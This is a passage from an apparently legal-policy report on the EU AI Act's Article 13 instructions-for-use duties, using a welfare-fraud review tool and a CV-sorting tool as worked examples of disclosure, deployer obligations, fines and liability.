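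Gao and colleagues present this as a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation consists of a single model. They also used American names and a bare yes-or-no question, so their figures do not apply to a German hospital's tool. Their results still show that changing the model can change which group is disadvantaged, even when both models come from the same company. If a provider replaces the model inside its CV tool, the hospital can learn almost nothing about the new version from the old group figures.

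A small test after the change would not be enough. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in only 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. At those rates, the expected result in a test of 200 pairs is about eight favouring the White name and four favouring the Black name, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Invented profiles are easy to produce, so a provider has little excuse for testing so few.

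The provider also needs to know when the model changes. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a recruitment system built from other companies' models. They note that the provider of the finished system is responsible for its compliance but may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier, before and after sale. The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires is the obvious place to demand notice of every model update.

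### One CV, two answers

A language model can also give different answers when asked the same question twice. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, and most products then pick a word at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Suppose the CV tool would shortlist a particular nurse's CV in 60% of runs. If another nurse submitted an identical CV and the hospital scored each once, there would be a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) that only one of them got an interview. The rejected nurse would have lost the interview by chance rather than through discrimination. If she complained and the hospital ran her CV again, it might get a different result and be unable to reconstruct the first. This randomness may also affect some groups more than others, for instance if results vary more for CVs with foreign qualifications.

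There is less evidence on this in hiring than on bias between groups. According to Webster, Rhea and colleagues audited two commercial tools that predict personality and found substantial instability when they changed details irrelevant to the job, such as the file format of a résumé. Rhea and colleagues distinguish between whether a candidate gets the same score each time and whether the candidates stay in the same order, which a provider could test separately. The order matters more for a hospital that interviews the top twenty candidates.

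A provider can hardly call this variation in scores unforeseeable, since it follows from a setting in its own product. The variation falls under the accuracy clause because it concerns how consistently the system performs. It also falls under the circumstances clause when combined with a strict cut-off. The provider can measure it by scoring each test CV 20 times instead of once.

Setting the temperature to zero, as Gao and colleagues did, makes the model choose its most probable answer each time. This removes most of the variation, although small differences in how servers calculate can still change an answer. The setting does not give the model better grounds for close decisions. A nurse whom the model would have shortlisted in 49% of runs is now almost always rejected, while one at 51% is almost always shortlisted.

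## What adequate instructions for use say

A provider may know exactly how often the review tool flags entitled claimants and still write instructions that mislead the officials who use it. Article 13(2) therefore requires instructions for use to be concise, complete, correct and clear, and the information in them to be relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. The Act does not define these words, but their ordinary meaning is a good starting point.

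| Criterion | Ordinary meaning | How the review tool's instructions could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | No longer than the reader needs | Ten pages about the algorithm precede the first warning |
| Complete | Everything Article 13(3) requires | They never mention that wrongful claims are rare |
| Correct | True of the version in use | They give error rates for a model the provider has since replaced |
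| Clear | Hard to misread | They call the tool "95% accurate" and leave it there |
| Relevant | Useful for a decision the deployer can make | They list error rates for thresholds the authority cannot select |
| Accessible | Easy to find and open | The only warning about suspending payments is in an annex |
| Comprehensible | Within the readers' knowledge | They state "PPV = 0.15" and do not explain it |

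The 95% figure is correct but unclear. Giving numbers of people instead of percentages helps. For *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to work out what medical test results meant. The doctors were right 10% of the time when the problem used percentages and 46% of the time when it used numbers of patients. Even then, more than half of their answers were wrong, so a provider should do the calculation for officials and tell them that, of every 100 people the tool flags, about 85 are entitled to their money.

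Whether instructions are comprehensible depends on the reader. Under Recital 72, which Mishcon de Reya reproduce, the instructions should be in a language that the target deployers easily understand, as each member state determines. Providers should also consider what those deployers can be expected to know. A benefits official who knows the rules on entitlement may never have come across a confidence interval, but the authority's statisticians need it to judge the tool, so one text will rarely suit both.

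### Complete and concise

Suppose the provider has identified 40 circumstances that may put claimants' rights at risk. Describing each in 120 words takes 4,800 words, which no official will reread before each review. If the provider lists only five, officials may read them, but the authority won't learn about the other 35.

Article 13(3) puts completeness ahead of brevity, because the instructions must contain "at least" the information it lists. A provider can therefore shorten its description of a circumstance but cannot omit a circumstance that the clause covers. A fair objection is that warnings don't protect anyone if the instructions are too long for people to read.

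Dividing the instructions into layers answers most of this objection. The first layer could be a single page for officials, listing the few most serious circumstances and what to do about each. The second could hold the full list, for the managers who decide whether to buy the tool and when to suspend payments. The third could hold test results for statisticians. This works only if the provider sorts the information honestly, since an authority should not have to open the third layer to discover that most of the tool's flags are wrong.

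Recital 72 also calls for illustrative examples "where appropriate", such as examples of a system's limitations and of uses the provider rules out. An example can replace a longer abstract explanation. The provider might describe a student whose income changes every month because she has had three short jobs. The tool gives her a high score, but her payslips match her claim and she is entitled to the benefit. Officials who read this example may look only for students with short jobs, so the provider should choose a typical case and mention that there are others.

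### A poor entry and an adequate one

A poor entry for the review tool might read as follows:

> The system is 95% accurate. Like all statistical systems, it may make errors. Users should use professional judgement and comply with applicable law.

The sentences are all true, but an official cannot tell from them which errors to expect, who bears the consequences or what to do differently in their work.

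The table below gives two adequate entries. The first concerns the low share of wrongful claims. The second uses the small test in which the tool wrongly flagged 6 of 60 people, here assumed to be claimants under 25, many of whom have irregular incomes.

| Part of the entry | Few claims are wrongful | Few young claimants tested |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstance | Where about 1% of claims are wrongful, most people the tool flags are entitled to their benefit | The tool may wrongly flag claimants under 25 more often than others |
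| Evidence | In 100,000 such claims, we expect 5,850 flags, of which 4,950 are wrong. About 15 in every 100 flags are right, and the true figure is probably between 10 and 20 | It wrongly flagged 6 of 60 entitled claimants under 25, against 100 of 2,000 others. The true rate for under-25s could be anywhere from about 5% to 20% |
| Right at risk | Social security and social assistance: people may lose income they are entitled to | Non-discrimination on grounds of age, as well as social assistance |
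| Sign to watch for | Officials confirm fewer than 10 or more than 20 in every 100 flags | Officials clear a larger share of flags for under-25s than for others |
| Action to take | Keep paying until an official has checked the evidence. Do not treat a failure to reply as proof. If you cannot review this many claims, use the higher threshold, which flags 1,590 but misses 400 wrongful claims instead of 100 | Have a second official check these flags before anyone suspends a payment. Send us the totals so that we can update this entry |

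The range of 10 to 20 comes from the confidence intervals from the provider's random sample of 2,000 claims. At a base rate of 1%, about 11% of flags are correct if sensitivity and the false positive rate are both at the worst end of their intervals, and about 20% are correct if both are at the best end.

A confirmation rate above 20% is a warning sign, though an authority might welcome it. If 5% of claims were wrongful instead of 1%, about half of the flags would be right, and officials would confirm about half of them. They would also confirm half if they had started accepting many of the flags without checking them properly. The authority can find out which it is by having an experienced official recheck a random sample of confirmed cases.

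The second entry discloses a suspected but unproven difference and gives the size of the test so that the authority can judge for itself.

### Trade secrets and missing information

Providers have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential. A competitor who knew exactly how the review tool weighs each fact could copy it, and a dishonest claimant could use the same knowledge to avoid being flagged.

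Article 13 has no exception for trade secrets, although lawmakers protected them in Article 53(1)(b). Punzi and colleagues explain that this protection limits what the maker of a general-purpose AI model must tell companies that build on it. The difference suggests that providers cannot cite secrecy as a reason to omit a circumstance that Article 13 requires them to disclose.

In practice, the conflict between disclosure and confidentiality is small, because a useful warning describes an effect and rarely needs to explain the mechanism. The provider can keep the formula confidential and still disclose that frequent changes in income raise a claimant's score. If the authority's statisticians need more detail, the provider can share it under a confidentiality agreement.

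Disclosure is harder when the provider does not have the information. The maker of the CV-sorting tool depends for it on the company that supplies its language model. According to Punzi and colleagues, the Act entitles the tool's maker only to a high-level description of the model, while the fuller technical file goes to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice for model suppliers adds little, and the AI Office has not yet published the model contract terms that could help.

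The tool's maker should then disclose what it does not know. It could write that the supplier has not revealed which CVs, if any, the model learned from, and that the maker tested the tool on applicants from six countries and cannot predict how it treats applicants from other countries. With this information, a hospital can check those other applications by hand.

### What Spain's supervisor recommends

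The most detailed official advice on Article 13 comes from the 16 *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA. The guides grew out of a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which Spanish companies with twelve high-risk systems received training and advice (AESIA, 2025). They are not binding and date from December 2025, before the Act was amended. AESIA promised to update them once the amendment passed.

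In its transparency guide, AESIA (2025) suggests putting the instructions on a web page, wiki or document outside the system. The suggested structure starts with the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, its intended uses, and uses to avoid and their risks. Accuracy, potential biases, possible attacks, data, logs and version history follow. The outline is sensible. A web page is easy to update, but the provider should keep dated copies so that an authority can later establish what the provider knew when it made a decision.

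However, AESIA reads the circumstances clause too narrowly, as a duty to ensure that deployers use a system for its intended purpose and not for others that could create risks. The clause also covers circumstances in which deployers use the system as intended. AESIA's suggested structure has the same gap. The rarity of wrongful claims does not fit under uses to avoid, biases or attacks, so a provider following the outline might mention it only as a detail of accuracy, or leave it out. A heading for "risks in intended use" would solve this. AESIA expects its guides to serve as a basis for the Commission's own, so those could have the same gap.

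One of AESIA's worked examples resembles the review tool. The system in it grants aid to families at risk of social exclusion and was trained on decades of records that mostly describe traditional families. AESIA wants the conditions of use to ensure equal treatment for others, such as single-parent families. An authority would find this promise less useful than a test result, such as the number of single-parent families tested and how often the system wrongly refused them. AESIA's advice on data is better because it identifies the kind of circumstance the instructions should name. It tells providers to check for families with no income record at all, because the system might exclude them from the process.

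AESIA's companion guide on risk management (2025) calculates risk as impact multiplied by probability. This common formula orders warnings badly. Suppose 90% of wrongly flagged claimants have to send in documents (impact 1 out of 10) and 2% lose their benefit (impact 10 out of 10). The paperwork scores 0.9 and the lost benefit 0.2, so the instructions would list the paperwork first. Sorting harms by severity, and using probability only to order equally severe ones, avoids this.

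AESIA also lists insurance among the ways to deal with a risk, since it transfers the cost to someone else. Insurance can protect a company's finances, but it doesn't replace a warning, because the claimant still loses her income.

### Standards still in draft

Harmonised standards would give providers more certainty than any guide, because providers that follow them are presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for standards for high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, by 21 October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

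| Draft | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Open for comment from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft of August 2026, with comments until 7 October |

The transparency draft matters most for Article 13. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework* says the draft contains requirements and guidance for AI systems in general, without a focus on any sector. The draft may therefore specify which headings the instructions need, but it is unlikely to specify what a benefits authority should be told about wrong flags.

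CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not say what level is acceptable. It counts quick reference guides, as well as instructions for use, among the documents that accompany a system, which fits a layered approach. It also defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. If the final version keeps this definition, it will support holding providers to what competent firms know rather than to every published finding.

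The drafts are not yet consistent. The risk draft refers readers to Part 1 of the trustworthiness series for "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of Part 1 from the same month, has only "Logging" in its title. Transparency has moved to Part 2 and human oversight to Part 3. AESIA's transparency guide also uses the old title, so a provider that relies on it could look for advice on instructions in the logging standard.

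In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, called for these standards to be made openly. Access is a practical problem for small providers and claimants' groups. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German listing for the draft on human oversight, prices it from €105.20. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified releasing the ones at issue. That ruling concerned finished standards, which claimants' groups can no longer influence.

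### Checklists and engineering records

Until the standards arrive, researchers' tools can help a provider to test its own draft. Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, the list of contents for a system's technical file, into 94 requirements and 488 questions for recruitment systems. Several of the questions would improve the review tool's instructions too:

- Have deployers commented on whether the instructions are clear and complete?
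- Can deployers carry out the recommended steps, and how much work do the steps take?
- If the provider considers separate figures for groups inappropriate, do the instructions say so?
- What should a deployer do with a case unlike those the provider tested?
- Is there a way to add unforeseen circumstances once they come to light in use?

The last question appears beside the accuracy clause, but it matters at least as much for the circumstances clause. The toolkit does not prescribe a method, but a workable one would be to date each new entry, send it to every customer and ask for confirmation that someone responsible has read it. If the maker of the CV tool learned that one phone app's exports lose their last page, and only updated a web page without announcing the change, recruiters using the tool that day would not find out.

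A provider could answer all 488 questions and still write poor instructions, since most of the questions are about whether information exists and few are about how readable it is. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the toolkit in real workplaces and leave this to future work.

Engineering records make it easier to keep instructions correct. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide from the appliedAI Institute, matches several points of Article 13(3) with records that developers may already keep. For instance, a log of experiments supplies the accuracy figures, and a model card, a short standard description of a model, supplies its limitations. The guide also separates information that stays the same for years, such as the intended purpose, from information that depends on the current model, so a provider that replaces the model can see which parts to rewrite.

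The guide puts the circumstances clause in the second group. That works for a bias the model learned from its data, but not for an authority's habit of suspending payments immediately. The habit will continue however often the model is replaced, and experiment logs will not reveal it. The provider has to talk to officials to find circumstances of this kind.

### Must the tool explain each flag?

An official who receives a flag will often want to know the reason for it, but specialists disagree about whether Article 13 obliges the provider to build a tool that can give one. Before the Act was adopted, Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues argued in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act* (2023) that it neither requires explanation techniques nor bans opaque models. In AESIA's example, however, the aid system must be able to tell a family why it refused aid and under what conditions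 it would have granted it.

The wording supports Panigutti and colleagues. The instructions must describe features that help to explain an output only "where applicable", which most naturally means where the system has them. Article 13(1) requires that deployers can "interpret" an output, which is different from explaining it. An official who knows that about 15 in 100 flags are right can interpret a flag without knowing what caused it. Article 13(1) also ties the degree of transparency to duties in Articles 16 to 27, which do not include the right of affected people to an explanation, set out in Article 86.

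The practical counterargument is that the authority needs to understand the tool's role to explain it. Under Article 86, it may have to explain that role and the main elements of its decision to a claimant. Officials also have to oversee the tool. An official who doesn't know why it flagged a claim must search the whole file, and under time pressure may just trust the flag.

On the better reading, Article 13 contains no general duty to explain every output, but some systems cannot meet paragraph 1 without explanations. The review tool is probably one of them, because it is meant to direct an official's attention, and "check the income records for March" does that far better than a score alone. A system that selects claims for a random audit would not need such explanations.

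AESIA would go further and build the aid system from decision trees and linear regressions, which people can read directly. It reasons that a neural network's extra accuracy might not matter there. That needs testing case by case. If the opaque model wrongly flagged half as many people, most claimants would benefit more from the fewer errors than from a readable explanation of a mistake.

Explanations can also mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old woman whose bank refuses her a loan and tells her that she would have received it with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She saves for two years and applies again at 34. The model may refuse her again, because age also affects the result and the explanation was true for a 32-year-old. The paper proves that such an explanation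 provides no reliable information about a model unless it also holds for similar cases.

Günther and colleagues propose adding a card to the explanation that states its limits. From the card for a model trained on German credit data, an applicant learns that saving 100 marks will get her the loan only as long as she does not open a checking account, and that a change of job or a new dependant could also alter the result. They designed a second card for SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction into contributions from each fact about a person. In one of their medical examples, the contribution of age appeared to rise as patients got older, while the predicted risk for the patient in question fell. The card carries a warning for the doctor when the chart and the prediction disagree in this way.

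The same mistake could happen with the review tool. If it displays "irregular income" beside a flag, an official may treat irregular income as evidence of a wrongful claim, when it is only a fact that raised the score. That misreading is foreseeable and may cause someone to lose her benefit, so the circumstances clause covers it. A provider that adds explanations must therefore also describe their limits. The cards could help with this, but Günther and colleagues have not tested them on users, and each explanation method and each use needs its own card.

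### Whether anyone writes or heeds the warnings

Developers tend to leave out limitations when they don't have to include them. In *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Most of them had no legal duty to write anything, so the study cannot be used to predict how providers will behave once Article 13 applies. But it suggests that the circumstances clause requires the part of the documentation that developers are least used to writing.

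There is some evidence that good warnings change what people do. For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong tested this with 225 people, who spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds with an AI's help. Descriptions of how well the AI performed on particular kinds of case could make participants more accurate, because they caught more of its failures and relied on it more when it was right. They had the descriptions in front of them during a short task, whereas an official may have read the manual months ago. A provider can reduce this gap by showing the relevant warning on the same screen as the flag.

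A clear warning can fail if the organisation has other priorities. HMRC suspended thousands of Child Benefit payments despite the Home Office's warning about the airline data, and no rewording of that warning would have prevented this.

A provider can at least run a small test to see whether its own text is at fault. It can give the entry on wrong flags to ten officials who have never seen the tool, and ask them how many of 100 flagged claimants are entitled to their benefit and what they would do next. If most of them answer "five", or would stop the payments first, the provider needs to rewrite the entry.

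## What disclosure and omission mean for deployers, affected people and liability

Even a warning that every official understands helps claimants only if the authority acts on it. Several of the deployer's duties depend on the instructions for use, so what a provider discloses or omits also affects impact assessments, explanations to claimants and claims for compensation.

### What a deployer must do with a warning

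According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use a high-risk system in line with its instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system based on the instructions and generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

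Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which gives parts of that text legal force. If the instructions tell authorities to keep paying claimants until an official has checked the evidence, an authority that stops payments as soon as the review tool flags a claim breaches Article 26. A sentence that only describes a risk has less effect. If the provider writes that most flags are wrong but recommends nothing, an authority that stops payments has not breached any instruction, although it would struggle to show that competent people were overseeing the tool. Providers who want deployers to act on a warning should therefore include an instruction that says what to do.

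Deployers are free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The provider of the review tool can require a check before payments stop, but it probably cannot decide which department does it.

Monitoring shows whether the disclosed figures hold in practice. The provider told the authority to expect officials to confirm between 10 and 20 of every 100 flags. If they confirm only four, the authority is investigating 24 entitled people for every wrongful claim it finds, instead of four to nine.

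Deployers must suspend use of a system if they have reason to consider that it may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. "Risk" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the Act. Article 79 uses the definition in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, under which a product presents a risk only if its potential for harm exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose or foreseeable use.

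A deployer therefore does not have to suspend a system just because the instructions disclose a circumstance. Otherwise the benefits authority would have to stop using the review tool after reading its instructions. A confirmation rate of four in 100 is more serious, because the authority accepted the tool based on a much better rate. It should report the result and, unless it soon finds a harmless explanation, stop using the tool.

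### Two impact assessments

The authority also needs the provider's information before it starts using the tool. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it must carry out a data protection impact assessment if its processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires deployers to use the Article 13 information for that assessment, so an assessment that ignored the disclosed error rates would be hard to defend.

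*Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires some deployers to make a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private entities that provide public services must make one for all Annex III systems except those in critical infrastructure. Banks and insurers must make one for systems used in credit scoring and in pricing life and health insurance.

Article 27 clearly covers the benefits authority. It probably also covers a private hospital that sorts nurses' CVs, because Recital 96 mentions healthcare among the public services that private entities provide. A supermarket that hired cashiers with the same tool would not have to carry out the assessment, although its applicants would face similar risks. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal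 procedural safeguards.

The assessment has six parts, and the provider can supply only some of the material for each.

| What Article 27(1) requires | What the instructions can supply | What the authority must add |
|---|---|---|
| The processes in which it will use the system | The intended purpose | Who receives a flag, and when payments stop |
| How long and how often it will use the system | The tool's expected lifetime | Whether it scores claims monthly or yearly |
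| The people and groups likely to be affected | The groups on which the provider tested the tool | How many of its claimants belong to each group |
| The specific risks of harm to them | The disclosed circumstances and error rates | Its own share of wrongful claims |
| How it will carry out human oversight | The recommended oversight measures | How many trained officials it has |
| What it will do if the risks materialise | Warning signs and suggested actions | Who can restore a payment, and how claimants complain |

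Article 27 expressly requires deployers to take the Article 13 information into account when they assess the risks of harm. If the provider leaves a circumstance out of the instructions, the deployer may well leave it out of the assessment too.

The authority can also calculate effects that the provider cannot, because it knows how many claimants it has, what share of claims are wrongful and how long it stops payments during a review. Suppose it has 40,000 claimants and 2% of claims are wrongful. Using the provider's disclosed sensitivity of 90% and false positive rate of 5%, it can expect the tool to flag 720 claims correctly and 1,960 wrongly, so about 27% of flags will be right. If it stops payments for six weeks during each review, 1,960 entitled people will go without their benefit for that time.

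Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* states that, in similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one the provider made. This saves work on the technical risks, but a provider's assessment will be a poor substitute if it assumes that payments continue during a review when the authority actually stops them. The deployer must update the assessment if any of its elements changes, and must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the deployer may refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

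On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, with a draft explanatory notice, and invited comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office developed the template with input from FRA, and the template's questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). The notice covers which deployers must make the assessment, when they must do it, and how their obligation relates to the provider's. The notice can explain how Article 27 divides the work between them, but it cannot change that division.

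The AI Office also invited deployers to test the draft template on one of their own systems and gave them until 4 December to express interest. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans an automated version.

The Act does not require anyone to consult the people affected. Under the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. CECU calls for active participation in these assessments. Participation could be very useful for the review tool, because a welfare adviser will know better than a software firm what happens to a family without savings when its benefit stops for six weeks.

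### What affected people can find out

A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is using the system. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A nurse applying for a job at a hospital is not yet one of its workers, so she depends on the first, more general duty.

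Neither duty requires the deployer to pass on the circumstances the provider has disclosed. A claimant may therefore learn that a tool scored her claim, but not that most of the people it flags are entitled to their money.

She may be able to read the instructions anyway, because providers of most Annex III systems must register them in a public EU database, and Annex VIII requires the registration to include the electronic instructions for use. Law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are exceptions, so asylum applicants could not look up the dialect tool there. Public authorities must also register their own use of a system, with a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 26 forbids them to use a system they find has not been registered.

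The database will probably help journalists, trade unions and welfare advisers more than individuals. Article 26 requires a deployer to reveal that it uses a high-risk system but does not expressly require it to name the product, so a rejected nurse may not know which entry to read.

Article 86 gives some people the right to obtain from a deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system, again except in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

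As Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows, the right in Article 86 is subject to exceptions in EU or national law and applies only where EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR already gives people meaningful information about the logic of certain solely automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-check case, the Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. Article 86 adds most where an official or recruiter makes the decision with a system's help, as with the review tool and the CV tool.

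It is unclear whether the explanation must include a known weakness of the system. The right concerns a particular decision, which suggests that it doesn't cover general error rates. But if an authority relied on the tool's flag, it can hardly explain the tool's role meaningfully to a 22-year-old claimant without saying that the tool may wrongly flag people under 25 more often. The better view is that a deployer should mention a circumstance the provider disclosed when it could have affected the decision.

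It is also unclear when claimants can first rely on Article 86. The 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk rules but not Article 86, which on its face has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. If a claimant relied on Article 86 before then, the authority would have a serious argument that it was not yet using a high-risk system in the legal sense.

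Anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but this does not guarantee a decision on the individual case. The amended Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documentation they need through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body could then compare the provider's risk file and instructions for use to see which circumstances the provider knew about but did not disclose.

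### When a provider leaves a circumstance out

Suppose the provider of the review tool knew that it wrongly flagged young claimants more often, but left this out of the instructions for use. If the market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think the tool presents a risk, Article 79 requires the authority to evaluate whether the tool complies with the Act. If the authority finds an infringement, it must require corrective action, withdrawal or recall, normally within 15 working days at most. The provider may be able to correct the fault by sending every customer a new entry if the missing text is the only problem, but that is not enough if retraining the tool could have reduced the difference in error rates.

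The provider may also face a fine. *Article 99*, a copy of the 2024 text, lists Article 16 among the finable duties, though not Article 13 itself. Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their systems comply with Articles 8 to 15, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that it also requires them to take corrective action. A provider that learns of a missing warning and does nothing can therefore infringe Article 16 in two ways. Providers based outside the EU are also covered, because the scope provision in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to anyone who places AI systems on the EU market.

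The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, and the 2026 amendment extends this to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. A small provider with a turnover of €40 million could pay at most €1.2 million, and a large group with a turnover of €2 billion could pay at most €60 million. Authorities must consider factors such as how serious the infringement was, how many people it affected and whether it was intentional or negligent.

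Deployers face the same maximum if they breach Article 26. Article 27 is not on the list, so the penalty for skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment will depend mainly on national law. Each member state also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies. A benefits authority that ignored a clear warning could therefore be fined in one country but not in another.

The AI Office has wider powers over the systems it supervises. Under the new Articles 75b and 75c, it can fine a company for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, including those not listed in Article 99. It can add periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to comply. It can also bind a company to its own commitments, such as a promise to rewrite its instructions.

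The AI Office generally has five years to act, and if an infringement is continuing, that period starts when the infringement ends. An omission should count as continuing for as long as the provider keeps supplying the incomplete instructions. The detailed procedure exists only in draft, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on that draft.

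All of this depends on somebody noticing the omission, so the staff and technical support that FRA (2025) recommends for oversight authorities also matter. An authority without a statistician could read the instructions for the review tool and see nothing wrong with "95% accurate".

### A compliant system that still presents a risk

An authority can intervene even when a provider's instructions are complete. Under Article 82, it may find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require the provider, deployer or other relevant operator to take appropriate measures.

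Suppose the provider has tested the review tool properly, reduced its errors as far as technically feasible and warned every customer to keep paying during a review. Several authorities stop payments anyway, and thousands of families lose income. The market surveillance authority could require the provider to set the higher threshold by default or display the warning beside every flag. It could also require those customers to stop suspending payments automatically.

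A provider that did everything the law required may still have to pay for changes under an Article 82 order, which it might consider unfair. The order is not a punishment, and the provider would be fined only if it failed to carry out its obligations. An authority can use this power only if the risk exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable, and the Commission reviews whether the national measure was justified. Claimants would be worse off if correct paperwork prevented an authority from stopping the harm.

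### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

Fines go to public funds, not to the people harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives individuals a right to compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without requiring them to prove fault. It expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

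A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product, including the instructions, and its reasonably foreseeable use. A missing warning can therefore make a product defective even if the software works as designed. For example, a system that invites people to cancer screening might overlook those who have recently changed doctors. Without a warning, a clinic would not know to invite these patients itself, and one of them might be diagnosed late.

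According to the directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. A long list of vague risks therefore gives a provider little protection from liability under the directive.

Breaching Article 13 can also make a claim easier to prove. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The circumstances clause protects health and safety as well as rights, so omitting the screening warning should trigger the presumption. This ground will not apply to an Annex III system sold before 2 December 2027, because Article 13 will not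 yet be mandatory. The directive keeps the defence based on the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may depart from it in some cases.

The directive compensates for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It does not cover property used only for work, or any data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. Its recitals state that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

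| What happens after a provider omits a warning | Does the directive cover it? | Another possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's cancer worsens because the system never invited her to screening | Yes, if she can establish the defect and its effect | National liability law |
| A claimant develops diagnosed depression after losing her benefit | Possibly, as psychological harm | National law, against the authority |
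| A claimant loses six weeks' income but suffers no injury | No | National law, against the authority |
| A nurse loses a job because the tool penalised her parental leave | No | Equality law, against the hospital |
| A provider's tool unlawfully reveals an applicant's illness | No, unless it causes damage that the directive covers | GDPR, against whoever is responsible for the processing |

The directive therefore does not cover most of the harms in the circumstances clause that concern rights rather than injury. One argument for this limit is that liability without fault is a heavy burden, and a manufacturer can insure against injuries more easily than against every employment decision its customers make. But the limit leaves a nurse with a claim mainly against the hospital, even if the provider caused the discrimination and hid it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that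 could have helped her by making fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Disclosure can help her claim against the hospital. Under EU equality law, an employer must prove that it did not discriminate once an applicant establishes facts that suggest it did. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant was not entitled to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count as evidence. A public entry stating that the tool ranks nurses returning from parental leave too low would give her a much better start. That advantage would also give the provider and its customers a reason to prefer vague wording, which is one reason fines for inadequate instructions matter.

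### Does disclosure shift the blame?

Critics can argue that disclosure lets a provider sell a flawed product and leave its customers to deal with the flaws. The provider writes one warning, which hundreds of deployers must then follow or risk a fine. Many deployers have no data scientists and little influence over the supplier. If something goes wrong, the provider can point to a warning that the deployer didn't follow.

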